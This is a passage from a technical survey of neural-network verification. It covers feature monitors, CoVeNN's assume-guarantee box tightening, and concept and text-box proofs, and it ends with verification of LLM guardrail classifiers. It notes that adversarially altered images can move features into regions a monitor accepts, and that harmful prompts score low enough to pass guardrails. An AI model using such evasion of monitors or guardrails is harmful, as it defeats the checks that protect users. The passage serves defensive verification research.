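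Such scores are difficult to combine with a proof. Hinkamp and colleagues exclude the most extreme 1% or 0.1% of values at each end of a neuron's range. At 1%, an ordinary image has about 2% of its neurons out of range, or some 350 of the 17,664, so the monitor has to allow many out-of-range values. They mention 10% of the neurons as a possible threshold. At that threshold, a monitor for 512 features would allow 51 of them to leave their ranges. The solver would then have to consider every choice of 51 features with no limit on their values, and the proof would almost certainly fail.

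Yahiaoui and colleagues' second score, the total distance by which the values exceed their ranges, is easier to use. If the monitor uses the raw features, a limit on this total is a set of linear inequalities, which a mixed-integer solver can handle. In the two-neuron example, a total excess of up to 0.2 allows a difference of at most 0.7, and the earlier proof works for any difference below 0.75. The proof would therefore still hold if the monitor allowed values slightly outside their ranges.

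None of these benchmarks directly measures whether a monitor makes a vehicle safer. Dario and colleagues come closer. They call an image dangerous if the network makes a mistake on it, and they measure three shares of images: dangerous and rejected, dangerous and accepted, and safe but rejected. Choosing a threshold by these measures requires examples of dangerous images as well as safe ones. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan likewise end their tutorial on monitors by stressing the importance of data from outside the operational domain.

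### A dangerous image with ordinary features

The most serious failures cause no warning, as in the earlier example of glare on the road. In the two-neuron network, suppose a photograph of a strong right-hand bend gets the features (0.5, 0). They satisfy every bound, so the monitor gives no warning. The characterizer gets 0.5 instead of the required 2 and returns "not bending right", and the tail outputs −1, which is far left.

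The proof still holds, because it covers only features the characterizer accepts, but the property the engineer cares about is false for this image.

No better monitor of the features could have detected the failure, because image B in the training data has exactly the same features and shows a road that doesn't bend right. Any monitor that reads only the features must return the same result for both images. If the engineer uses Wu and colleagues' monitor and records the failed image, the monitor can return "uncertain" for that image, but it will also return "uncertain" for image B.

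An attacker can cause the same kind of failure by altering an image so that its features move to a dangerous but familiar region. Dario and colleagues list such attacks as a known cause of mistakes that look normal to a monitor of the input data. The 2d/(n + 1) calculation does not cover these attacks, because an attacker does not choose images at random.

Detecting these failures requires information that does not pass through the front part. On a mapped motorway, a satellite receiver and a digital map could provide the road's curvature, which the vehicle could compare with the characterizer's output. Dario and colleagues use a related idea in their runway study. Before the network processes an image, one monitor uses the aircraft's position and attitude to check whether it is in the approach region they designed the system for. This check can't detect a blurred or foggy image, because blur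 and fog don't change the aircraft's position, so they add a monitor for the image and another for the network's internal values. A monitor at the cut layer can't replace the other two, because each detects different problems.

Position data are also useful for building the interface set. In the runway study, 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (64%) came from the intended approach region, and Dario and colleagues removed the rest. An engineer who skipped this step would build a box that included features from conditions in which the system is not meant to operate, and would have to prove the property for those features too.

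### The claim an engineer may make

Let a silent violation be an image of a right-hand bend on which the network steers far left and the monitor raises no warning. As shown earlier, the proof leaves silent violations possible only on bends that the characterizer misses, and the probability of such a miss is γ. An engineer can state the result as follows:

> Under the conditions the test images came from, there is a probability of at most γ that an image shows a strong right-hand bend, the network steers far left, and the monitor raises no warning.

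If the vehicle ignores warnings, the bound on violations is γ plus the probability of a warning. With γ = 2% and a warning rate of 0.2%, the network could violate the property on up to 2.2% of images. The bound for right-hand bends alone is higher, because γ is a share of all images (see the section on characterizers).

The claim depends on several conditions, each of which needs its own evidence.

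| Condition | Evidence | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| The UNSAT answer is correct | An exact solver, preferably with a second tool or an independently checked certificate | A bug or rounding error in the solver |
| The vehicle runs the network and characterizer that the solver analysed | Comparison of the installed files with the verified ones | Retraining, compression or a different number format |
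| The monitor tests every bound in the proof before the controller uses the output | Code review and timing tests | A missing difference bound, or a warning that comes too late |
| The vehicle responds safely to a warning | Tests of the complete vehicle | No working fallback |
| γ is no higher than stated | Labelled images that trained neither the network nor the characterizer | Too few bends, or many frames of the same bend |
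| The conditions of use match those of the test images, and nobody alters the images | Checks of location and weather, and protection of the camera | New roads, snow, or an attack |

The toolbox nn-dependability-kit, which Cheng and colleagues adapted for the Audi network, organizes such evidence using Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that divides a safety claim into smaller claims until each has direct support. The toolbox provides coverage measures, formal proofs, and monitors that check during operation whether a decision resembles the training data.

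In a diagram of this kind, the proof about the tail supports one small claim, and the monitor connects that claim to the images the vehicle encounters. The claim that the characterizer recognises right-hand bends needs a separate branch, supported by tests on labelled images. Without this branch, the diagram wrongly suggests that the solver has proved something about roads rather than features.

### Assumptions about the outputs

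Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, place the assumption on the perception network's outputs instead of inside the network. They analyse the rest of the system without the network and automatically derive the assumption that the network's sequence of outputs must satisfy for the system to remain safe. This assumption is the weakest possible, so it permits every network that would keep the system safe. A monitor can then check the outputs during operation. The researchers demonstrated the method on an autonomous aircraft with a complex perception network.

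This approach needs no cut layer, interface set or characterizer, and it doesn't depend on the size of the network. It also covers the whole system's behaviour over time, whereas the proof about the tail covers one image at a time. A single bad steering suggestion may be harmless if the next ones correct it, and an assumption about sequences can allow for that. But the analysis gives no evidence in advance that a particular network will satisfy the assumption, and if the network often violates it, the monitor will often have to intervene.

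Checking outputs also raises the question of whether the method of Cheng and colleagues is needed. A vehicle could run the characterizer on every image and warn whenever the characterizer returns 1 and the tail suggests steering far left. This check needs no solver or interface set. It detects every violation that the proof rules out, even outside S̃, and would not have raised a false alarm at (1.8, 0.9).

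The proof has two advantages over this check. It shows before the vehicle is released that the combination can't occur inside S̃, so the engineer knows the vehicle will never need a fallback for that reason while its features stay there. The feature monitor also reports images far from the calibration data, where the characterizer is untested and may be wrong. The characterizer is small, so an engineer can use both checks. Neither would detect the right-hand bend with the features (0.5, 0).

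## Proving the assumption about the earlier layers instead of monitoring it

An engineer needs the runtime monitor because nobody has proved that the front part keeps its features inside S̃. With such a proof, the second premise of the assume-guarantee rule would hold for every input in a stated set, and so would the result about the tail. Bound propagation produces a box S that provably contains the features, but S is often so loose that the tail check fails. CoVeNN (Duong, Shriver, Nguyen and Dwyer, NeurIPS 2025) starts from such a box and tries to tighten it until the check succeeds.

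*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* describes a tool that takes a network, a set of inputs and a property. In the paper's tests, the set contains all versions of one image in which each pixel changes by at most ε, as in other work on local robustness.

### How CoVeNN tightens a box

1. CoVeNN splits the network into K subnetworks. Each cut between two subnetworks needs its own interface set.
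2. It propagates bounds from the input set to the first cut, from the resulting box to the second cut, and so on to the output. These outer boxes contain every value that can occur. If the bounds on the output already rule out a violation, the tool returns UNSAT and stops.
3. For each neuron at a cut, it uses gradients to search for inputs that make the neuron's value as small or as large as possible. The extremes it finds form an inner box, which other inputs may exceed.
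4. It guesses a box between the inner and outer ones.
5. It runs an existing verifier on the subnetwork before the cut to check whether the guessed box contains all of that subnetwork's outputs.
6. If a guessed bound fails, it widens that bound to one the verifier has proved.
7. After treating every cut in this way, it runs the verifier on the last subnetwork, with the final box as input set. If the property holds, the tool returns UNSAT. If not, it begins another round at step 3, and after a fixed number of rounds it returns "unknown".

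Suppose a neuron ranges from l to u in the inner box and from L to U in the outer box. The guess in step 4 runs from l − F·(l − L) to u + F·(U − u), where F is between 0 and 1. With F = 0 the guess is the inner box, which would probably fail because the search rarely finds the true extremes. With F = 1 it is the outer box, which is certain to hold but gains nothing.

Step 6 makes a failed guess useful. If the guess is Y ≥ −3, the verifier computes a lower bound on Y + 3. A bound of 0 or more proves the guess. If the bound is only −1, the verifier has still proved that Y ≥ −4, and the tool keeps this weaker inequality. It can still be tighter than the bound from step 2, because the verifier now works on a single inequality and can use branch and bound.

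Each neuron adds two inequalities to check, one for each end of its range, so the tool tightens the bounds of only the P neurons with the widest ranges in each round.

The inner box resembles S̃ because both come from values that the network actually computed. But CoVeNN uses the inner box only to guess a bound, which the verifier must prove before CoVeNN relies on it.

### The two-neuron example

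Duong and colleagues illustrate the method on a small network with two inputs, x1 between −2 and 2 and x2 between −1 and 1. The property to verify is that the first output is always greater than the second. CoVeNN splits the network into a front part and a tail at a layer with two neurons.

| Box | First neuron | Second neuron | Do all features lie inside? | Is the tail safe on the whole box? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
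| Outer | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | Proved | Not proved |
| Inner | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 | No, counterexamples exist | Not needed |
| Guess | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 | Not proved | Not needed |
| Corrected | −4 to 4 | −7 to 7 | Proved | Proved |

The corrected box follows from the guess by the rule in step 6. The verifier could not prove that the first neuron is at least −3, but it fell short by only 1, which proves a bound of −4. For the second neuron it fell short of −5 by 2, which gives −7. The upper bounds work in the same way. The corrected box has 56% of the area of the outer box, and this reduction is enough for the tail to pass. (The guess is only illustrative. With the factor of 0.5 that the paper mentions, the formula would give −3.5 to 3.5 and −7 to 7.)

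In their conference slides, Duong and colleagues put a cross in the last column for the inner box and the guess. Both boxes are useless because the front part can produce features outside the inner box, and the verifier could not rule out features outside the guess. The cross can't mean that the tail is unsafe in these boxes, because both lie inside the corrected box, where the tail is proved safe.

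The same reasoning works for any number of subnetworks. For any input in the stated set, the values at the first cut lie in the first box. The second subnetwork maps every point in the first box into the second, and so on up to the last box. The last subnetwork satisfies the property on every point in that box. Poor samples from the gradient search can waste time or leave a box loose, but they can't produce a false proof. The argument requires the underlying verifier to be sound, since a single false UNSAT would invalidate the result.

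### What CoVeNN proved

Duong and colleagues tested the tool on seven networks, with 20 properties each. Four are residual networks that classify small CIFAR-10 photographs, and their properties concern local robustness. The other three are variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it. Their properties require every reconstructed pixel value to stay within a fixed amount of the original when the input changes slightly.

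The table shows how many of the 20 properties each method proved, with NeuralSAT as the underlying verifier. Each method had 3,600 seconds per property, and CoVeNN was also limited to four rounds per property.

| Network | Layers | Neurons | Parameters | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN without refinement | CoVeNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, basic | 20 | 43,000 | 10,000 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 39,000 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
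| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 15,000 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Residual, 6 blocks | 20 | 283,000 | 113,000 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Residual, 12 blocks | 38 | 627,000 | 230,000 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Residual, 18 blocks | 56 | 700,000 | 348,000 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Residual, 36 blocks | 110 | 1,032,000 | 706,000 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Total (of 140) | | | | 14 | 45 | 95 |

The largest network has more than a million neurons, close to the size that Cheng and colleagues considered out of reach in 2019. But it has few parameters for its depth, and its input is a 32-by-32-pixel photograph.

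Most of the improvement comes from lower memory use. NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN ran out of graphics memory on the deeper networks, while CoVeNN stayed within the limit because it handles one subnetwork at a time. Duong and colleagues reran the cases that ran out of memory on the processor, with 128 gigabytes of main memory, but either the operating system stopped the two verifiers or a single pass of computing bounds took more than 30 minutes.

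Refinement added 50 proofs, 41 of them on the autoencoders and 9 on the residual network with 18 blocks. On the basic and wide autoencoders, it tightened 91% and 81% of the neurons and narrowed their ranges by 31% and 21%. On the network with 18 blocks, it tightened only 6% of the neurons and narrowed their ranges by about 5%, yet the number of proofs doubled. Tighter boxes may not fully explain the gains, because the version without refinement stops after the first pass of bounds and never runs the complete search on the last subnetwork. Running that search on the untightened box would have separated the two effects.

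The number of neurons tightened per round, P, also matters. The tool proved 83 properties with P = 64 and 91 or 92 with P = 256, compared with 95 for the best setting. The boxes stay loose if P is too small, and checking all the guessed bounds uses up the hour if it is too large. On the deep autoencoder, refinement was still running at the time limit for 15 of the 20 properties. Changing the factor F made almost no difference.

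CoVeNN also works with other verifiers. With α,β-CROWN it proved 59 properties, compared with 11 for α,β-CROWN alone. It proved 49 properties on the residual networks, compared with 51 when using NeuralSAT, and 10 on the autoencoders, compared with 44. Duong and colleagues attribute the lower autoencoder result to α,β-CROWN's limited support for transposed convolutions, the layers that enlarge the code back into an image. They also did not tune α,β-CROWN as its developers do for competitions.

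The researchers deliberately built networks that exceed the limits of existing tools, so the total of 95 against 14 should not be read as a typical improvement. The tool offers little gain on smaller networks. It left the residual network with 6 blocks in one piece and proved the same 11 properties as NeuralSAT. Because the tool did not cut this network, the result does not show how much precision is lost by cutting.

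### What "unknown" means

CoVeNN returns UNSAT or "unknown" but never SAT, because a violating point in the last box might not come from any input. An "unknown" can mean that the property is false, that a box is too loose, or that the tool ran out of time or rounds.

In these tests, 98 of the 140 properties are known to hold, including three that the best setting of CoVeNN did not prove. No tool in the study proved or refuted the other 42. The engineer could try to refute each of these by running the whole network on changed versions of the original image and looking for one that violates the property. This search takes far less memory than a proof.

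More rounds can't always turn an "unknown" into a proof. In the earlier small network with the tail y = b − a, even the tightest box could not rule out y ≥ 0.5, so CoVeNN could never prove that property with the same cut. The proof needs a relation between the features, such as b ≤ a/2, but CoVeNN's assumptions are ranges for single neurons. Ranges do have the advantage of working with any activation function, not just ReLU.

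Duong and colleagues note that the tool does not yet learn from violating points. They plan to use these points to identify which dimensions of a box need tightening, which would be more selective than always choosing the widest ranges. In the two-neuron example, if every violating point had the second neuron below −7, the tool could focus on that neuron's lower bound.

### Exact search on the suffix only

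Li and colleagues use a simpler scheme for Ising machines, which have a limited number of binary variables, called spins. An ordinary computer bounds the front part of the network, or prefix, using intervals or CROWN, which gives a box at the cut. The Ising machine handles only the tail, or suffix. It searches for the point in the box with the smallest margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a competing class. If the smallest margin is positive for every competing class, the network is robust.

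The saving matters because a direct translation of a network encodes continuous values as strings of bits, and each bit takes a spin. Even translating a whole shallow ReLU network that classifies iris flowers took between 198 and 338 spins on average, depending on how much the input could change. Li and colleagues also describe a hybrid method in which the Ising machine generates a candidate phase for each ReLU and an ordinary computer handles the continuous values. The number of spins then depends mainly on the number of ReLUs in the suffix.

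Li and colleagues report no experiment on the split between prefix and suffix, so the spins saved and the precision lost in practice are unknown. Their results are for the encodings and search methods applied to whole networks. An engineer could estimate the loss for a particular image by comparing the smallest margin over the box, which is at most the true minimum, with the smallest margin that an attack on the whole network finds, which is at least the true minimum. If the first is −0.4 and the second is 0.3, the box may be too loose to prove a property that holds. If they are 0.2 and 0.3, the box is tight enough to prove the property.

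The scheme is similar to CoVeNN's first pass followed by a full search on the last subnetwork, but it never goes back to tighten the box. In the two-neuron example, it would have stopped at the outer box, where the tail did not pass.

The guarantee also depends on the Ising machine finding the true minimum. On a sigmoid version of the iris classifier, an exact solver found 53 vulnerable flowers at one size of change, while the Ising machine found 52. Treating "no violation found" as a proof would have meant declaring the missed flower safe. Li and colleagues say that their exactness results apply to the mathematical formulation, not to heuristic hardware. A proof requires an exact method to confirm that no better solution exists.

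### Reusing part of a proof

Researchers had split proofs at a hidden layer before CoVeNN. In 2019 Gopinath, Converse, Păsăreanu and Taly published Prophecy, a tool that infers properties of a layer. Each property is a pattern of ReLUs that are on or off, and it can split a proof into two parts. The first part shows that every input in the stated set produces the pattern, and the second shows that every input with the pattern gives the desired output.

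Duong and colleagues list several limits of this approach. A person has to choose the layer, the patterns come from a decision tree built on training data, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and the tool does not refine a pattern that fails. They add that it does not support residual networks and that its published results cover only a few small networks. This is a competitor's assessment, but the patterns do share a weakness with the on-off monitors described earlier, since neither places an upper limit on a neuron's value.

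A box at the cut can also be reused for other images. Suppose a verifier has proved that the tail predicts "truck" for every point in a box. If the features of a second truck photograph provably stay inside that box under all permitted changes, the network is robust for that photograph too. Checking this requires a new analysis of only the front part. Researchers call such a stored region a proof template. Cheng and Yan used the same containment check to reuse a proof after enlarging their interface box.

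Templates save work only if different images lead to overlapping regions. Overlap is more likely near the output, where a classifier tends to bring images of the same class together, but using a template there still means analysing most of the network again for each image.

In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store partial results instead of whole boxes. These results are combinations of ReLU phases that branch and bound has ruled out. For example, a verifier may have shown that no violation is possible with neuron A on and neuron B off. This conflict stays valid for any later query on the same network whose input set and forbidden outputs lie within those of the earlier query, because any violation in the later query would be a violation in the earlier query too.

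During the later query, a logic solver compares each branch with the stored conflicts. If a branch has A on and B off, the verifier can discard it. If it has A on and B undecided, B must be on, so the verifier doesn't have to split on B. Elsaleh and colleagues built this into the Marabou verifier and tested it on three tasks that produce series of related queries, such as finding the largest ε for which an image is safe. Verification became up to 1.9 times faster.

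Their method does not split the network, but it needs a series of queries that get narrower, and CoVeNN's rounds produce one. When a box shrinks from [−5, 5] to [−4, 4], the new query on the tail is narrower than the old one, so every stored conflict remains valid. The same is true when an engineer adds difference bounds to S̃. If an engineer enlarges a box, as Cheng and Yan did, the stored conflicts may no longer be valid.

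### Proved and monitored assumptions compared

| | Proved box S, as in CoVeNN | Estimated box S̃, with a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| How the engineer describes the inputs | A formula over pixels | A characterizer that reads the features |
| Evidence that the features lie in the box | A proof for every input in the set | Recorded features, then a check of each new image |
| Effect of a deliberate attack | None, if the altered image is still in the set | The features may move to a dangerous point inside the box |
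| Inputs in the published tests | One image with small changes | Images from one segment of the A9 motorway |
| Main remaining problem | The set omits almost all real images | The characterizer may be wrong |

The proved assumption needs no monitor because it holds for every input in the stated set, even the worst one.

But the proof, like others about local robustness, covers only images very close to one photograph. To rely on it while driving, the vehicle would have to check that the current image is one of these, and nearly every image would fail. Running a new proof around each camera image would avoid this, but CoVeNN needed up to an hour per property, and a camera can record 30 images per second.

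CoVeNN therefore addresses the size of the network but not the specification obstacle. An engineer could let every pixel range from 0 to 1 and add a characterizer to the tail to make "the road bends right" a condition on the features again. CoVeNN could then tighten S, but even the tightest S would include the features of noise images, which may prevent the proof.

An engineer can also combine the two approaches by proving some bounds and monitoring others. In the earlier steering example with features n1 and n2, the proof did not depend on the box's limits. The engineer could take those limits from S, which holds for every image, and monitor only the difference n1 − n2. The solver would have to search a larger region, but an image with unusually large features would cause a warning only if it also broke the bound on the difference.

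Image generators offer another way to combine them. With a generator, an engineer can define "bends right" as a range of curvatures, but this method has been limited to small images because the generator and the perception network must be analysed together. CoVeNN could split the combined network at the image or at a narrower layer, and its autoencoder tests already include the transposed convolutions that many generators use. The resulting proof would not require monitoring the features, but it would still cover only generated images.

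## Checking the classifier on top of a large pretrained encoder

Many classifiers now sit on top of a pretrained encoder, a network already trained on a huge collection of images or text. Such an encoder can have billions of parameters, far more than any network in CoVeNN's tests. The engineer runs each input through the encoder and trains one or a few layers on the features it outputs. The natural place to cut such a system is between the encoder, which is the front part, and the added layers, which are the tail, or head. The tools described so far cannot prove tight bounds on the features of so large an encoder, so the studies below estimate their boxes from data, as Cheng and colleagues did for S̃.

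The researchers do not seem to have taken the split between encoder and head from Cheng and colleagues. Neither Mangal and colleagues nor Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, cite that work. Mangal and colleagues took the split from research on how networks represent human concepts. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, started from the usual design of a text classifier, which already has two parts. Kezins and colleagues adapted their boxes from a 2023 paper by Casadio and others.

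The text studies also simplify the query by using one box as both the interface set and the characterizer. For example, the box encloses the features of known harmful prompts, and the solver treats every point inside it as harmful.

### Describing a vision model's features in words

Mangal and colleagues verified a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into ten classes, such as truck, car and plane, with 96.73% test accuracy. The photographs come from RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 pictures in which people have marked 18 attributes, including wheels and wings. A typical property is "if the network predicts truck, wheels are more strongly present than wings". The researchers regard such properties as a check that the network predicts "truck" for the right reasons.

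The researchers used CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, to measure how strongly a concept is present. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and its training makes the features of an image point in nearly the same direction as those of its caption. To find the direction for "metallic", the researchers put the word into dozens of caption templates, ran the captions through the text encoder and averaged the resulting features, which required no labeled images.

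The ResNet18 produces 512 features, but they don't correspond to CLIP's 512 features. The researchers therefore fitted an affine map, which multiplies the ResNet18 features w by a matrix M and adds a vector d:

z = M·w + d

They chose M and d to make z as close as possible to CLIP's features for the same training image. The strength of a concept is the cosine of the angle between z and the concept's direction. With this map, the solver never has to analyse CLIP's image encoder.

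On the test images, the map had an R² of 0.786, so it accounts for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's features. To check whether the concept strengths made sense, the researchers listed the attributes that people had marked on more than 70% of the images in each class. Trucks have 6 such attributes and 12 others, which gives 72 comparisons of the form "wheels over wings", out of 522 across the ten classes. For trucks and cars, the comparisons held on most test images of the class, except for those involving the attribute "text".

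The map can also pass on the ResNet18's mistakes. CLIP correctly classifies one photograph of a plane, while the ResNet18 predicts "ship". CLIP's classifier also returned "ship" when the researchers applied it to the photograph's mapped features. A proof of "if truck, then wheels over wings" would describe only the mapped features, as with a characterizer that shares its features with the tail, and the photograph itself might show no wheels.

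### The linear program and its counterexamples

For each class, Mangal and colleagues built boxes in three ways:

- One box around the features of all images that the network assigns to the class.
- One box around only the images that it assigns to the class correctly.
- Several small boxes, each around images with the same pattern of neurons. They found the patterns with the method behind Prophecy, and obtained 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

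The query for "if truck, then wheels over wings" asks for 512 features w that meet four conditions:

1. Each feature lies within its bounds.
2. The score for "truck" is at least as high as each of the nine other scores.
3. z = M·w + d.
4. Wings are more strongly present in z than wheels.

The fourth condition compares two cosines. Cosines are not linear in z, but the comparison is, because both cosines are divided by the length of z. For example, suppose z has two numbers, the direction for wheels is (1, 0) and the direction for wings is (0, 1). If z = (3, 4), its length is 5 and the cosines are 3/5 and 4/5, so the solver only needs to compare 3 with 4. All four conditions are therefore linear, which explains why each query took only seconds.

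The researchers also used the solver to find the largest violation ε, the amount by which the wrong concept exceeds the right one (4 − 3 = 1 in the example). They tested only comparisons that held on more than 95% of the training images, but the solver still found violations in the large boxes. For trucks, ε was smallest for "rectangular over patterned" and much larger for "wheels over coloured eyes".

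The second kind of box gave smaller violations than the first for every property. The researchers expected this, since a network should satisfy more of the properties on images it classifies correctly. But the second box is built from a subset of the same images, so it lies inside the first, and its largest violation can't be higher, whichever images they leave out. To separate the two effects, they could have removed the same number of correctly classified images at random and compared the results.

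Violations were even lower in the small boxes, and different boxes satisfied different properties. Two truck boxes and one car box had no violations, but each contained only one image, so the solver had tested only that image. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much like local robustness. They found that many of the violations came from noise in the boxes, meaning features that no realistic image produces.

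They also verified CLIP itself as a classifier, without the affine map. Each box extended a fixed number of standard deviations on either side of a class's average feature values. The solver found a counterexample to every property, even when the boxes extended only 0.25 standard deviations. The largest violation grew from about 0.3 in these boxes to about 6 in boxes that extended 2 standard deviations. Part of this growth may come from how ε is defined. If z doubles from (3, 4) to (6, 8), ε doubles from 1 to 2 although both cosines stay the same.

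To check that the boxes represented real images, the researchers generated pictures from the centre of the box for cars, and these had recognisable car features. But this is only weak evidence about the rest of the box. If the 512 features were independent and normally distributed, fewer than one image in ten billion would lie within 2 standard deviations of the average on all of them. Real features are correlated, so the share must be higher, and counting the training images inside each box would measure it.

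Mangal and colleagues suggest checking the properties on each image while the system runs. This would avoid the problem of choosing a region and would need neither a box nor a solver.

### Boxes around sentences

Choosing a region is harder for text, because a sentence can't change by a tiny amount the way a pixel can. An encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, but most such lists correspond to no sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. A solver may therefore prove a classifier correct throughout a region that contains hardly any sentences.

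They studied two chatbot tasks. The first is to detect questions about whether the chatbot is a robot, since new laws require chatbots to disclose this. The second is to detect medical questions, which the chatbot may need to avoid answering. Their tail takes 30 numbers per sentence and has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and two outputs. It classifies about 94% of the test sentences correctly on both tasks.

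The simplest region is a cube, in which every number can vary by ε on either side of its value for one sentence. The researchers also built boxes from variants of a sentence, which they made by adding typing errors, changing or reordering words, or having a language model rephrase it. Each box spans the smallest to the largest value of each number across the variants.

Before drawing a box, they rotated the axes to line up with the directions in which the sentences vary most, which makes the box smaller. A rotated box can capture relations between features, as difference bounds do. In the earlier two-neuron steering example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees would turn the box into bounds on the sum and difference of the features.

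The table shows the number of boxes for which the verifier ERAN proved that the classifier gives the right answer at every point inside. It also shows how many of a large set of automatically generated variants fall inside at least one box.

| Region | Robot questions: boxes proved | Robot questions: variants inside | Medical questions: boxes proved | Medical questions: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
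| Cube around each sentence, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube around each sentence, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around each sentence and its variants | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One box for the whole class | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

(For the boxes in the third row, the researchers used word changes for the robot questions and rephrasings for the medical ones. They shrank the boxes in the last row until they excluded all known sentences from the other class.)

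The smallest cubes are easy to prove safe but contain almost no other sentences. Larger cubes contain many more, but most of the proofs fail. Whether a proof succeeds depends on a region's shape as well as its size. For the medical questions, the boxes around variants have on average 200 times the volume of the larger cubes, yet ERAN proved ten times as many of them safe.

A better solver and different training both increased the number of proofs. Marabou, which is complete, proved 11.69% of the boxes around word changes and 61.57% of those around rephrasings. Training the classifier on the worst points the researchers could find inside the boxes raised these shares to 45.12% and 82.24%. Adding the variants to the training data as ordinary examples did not help, and on the medical questions it lowered the share of proved boxes from 61.57% to 38.22%. With the classifier trained on the worst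 points, α,β-CROWN proved 88.41% of the medical boxes.

The percentages of variants inside count every box, including those the solver could not prove. If proved and unproved boxes contained variants equally often, only about 22% of the variants of robot questions would lie in a proved box, even after the special training. The test variants also come from the same kinds of automatic change as the boxes, so questions people phrase in new ways might fall inside less often.

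A box can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. When Casadio and colleagues had a language model rephrase a question about whether the user was chatting with a human, one result was a question about whether someone enjoys conversation. If the new question's features lie inside a proved box for robot questions, the proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it. They introduce the embedding error, which measures how often a verified region contains sentences of the wrong class, and test for such sentences using altered sentences from the other class. They recommend reporting this error alongside the share of boxes proved and the share of variants inside them.

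Such errors do less harm with a separate characterizer, because its false alarms only make a property harder to prove. In the text studies, the property would require the wrong output for the misplaced sentences, and a successful proof would show that the classifier gives that output.

### The worst point in a box

Kezins and colleagues applied the same approach to guardrail classifiers, which block language model inputs or outputs that seem harmful. Developers usually evaluate these classifiers by red-teaming, in which people or programs search for harmful prompts that get through, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

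The researchers trained three guardrail classifiers to detect toxic language, using BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B as encoders. The encoder condenses a whole prompt into one list of features x. The tail multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w1·x1 + … + wd·xd + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The classifier blocks the prompt if the score is above a threshold τ. To verify a box of harmful features, the researchers only need to find its lowest score. Since σ always rises with its input, the lowest score occurs where the sum is smallest. Within a box, each feature can vary independently, so they can minimise each term separately. A term with a positive weight is smallest at the feature's lower bound l, and a term with a negative weight is smallest at its upper bound u. The smallest possible sum is therefore

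z_min = min(w1·l1, w1·u1) + … + min(wd·ld, wd·ud) + b

If σ(z_min) is above τ, the classifier blocks every point in the box, and the answer is UNSAT. Otherwise the answer is SAT, because the point with the smallest sum lies in the box and is a counterexample. The calculation is exact, and the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of features. A rotated box needs no extra approximation, because rotating the weights in the same way leaves every score unchanged.

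For example, a classifier might use three features with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, b = −0.5 and a threshold of 0.5. Three harmful prompts have the following feature values.

| Prompt | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum including b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| R | 1.5 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.73 |

The box runs from 1 to 2 for x1, from 0 to 2 for x2 and from −1 to 1 for x3. The smallest sum in the box is 2·1 − 1·2 + 0.5·(−1) − 0.5 = −1, at the point (1, 2, −1). The score there is 0.27, so the answer is SAT, although the classifier blocks all three prompts. If x2 never exceeded 0.5, the smallest sum would be 0.5 and the lowest score 0.62, and the answer would be UNSAT.

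### Why every answer was SAT

Kezins and colleagues built their boxes from 10,000 harmful prompts in ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech. For each classifier, they tested a single box around all the prompts and a set of smaller boxes around clusters of them. They tested each configuration at two thresholds. The optimal threshold best balances detecting harmful prompts against raising false alarms on a test set of 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. The pessimistic threshold is the lowest score of any harmful prompt in that test set. Every configuration returned SAT at both thresholds.

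| Classifier | Optimal threshold | Pessimistic threshold | Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.003 |

The last column explains the result for the single boxes. A box drawn around all 10,000 prompts contains the ones the classifier fails to block, and each of these is a counterexample. The researchers had to run every prompt through the encoder to build the box, and computing the scores at the same time would have revealed the failures before any verification.

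Kezins and colleagues cite the low-scoring prompts as evidence that the SAT answers reflect real failures, not just empty parts of the box. The failures are real, but the SAT answer adds almost nothing to a list of misclassified prompts. The smaller boxes could be more informative, since the clustering method can leave unusual prompts outside every cluster. But Kezins and colleagues do not say which clusters contain the low-scoring prompts, and they give only one answer for each set of boxes, so some boxes may have passed.

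A better test would build boxes only from prompts that the classifier blocks, as Mangal and colleagues did with correctly classified images. But the check would probably still return SAT, because the worst corner of a box with hundreds of features is so extreme. Suppose 768 features contribute equally and independently to the sum, and each ranges over 4 standard deviations on either side of its average. At the worst corner, every feature is at its least favourable limit, and the sum is about 110 of its own standard deviations below average. Unequal contributions would reduce this number, but prompts would still be very unlikely to come near the corner.

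The boxes also miss many harmful prompts. In a separate test, the researchers built each box from 9,900 harmful prompts and checked how many of 100 others had features inside it. The single box for GPT-2 contained 83% of them, but it also contained a large share of the benign prompts, so an UNSAT answer for this box would have guaranteed false alarms. The single box for Llama contained only 23%, and splitting it into clusters raised this to at most 28%. Kezins and colleagues attribute the low figure to Llama's representations of harmful content being spread over a large region.

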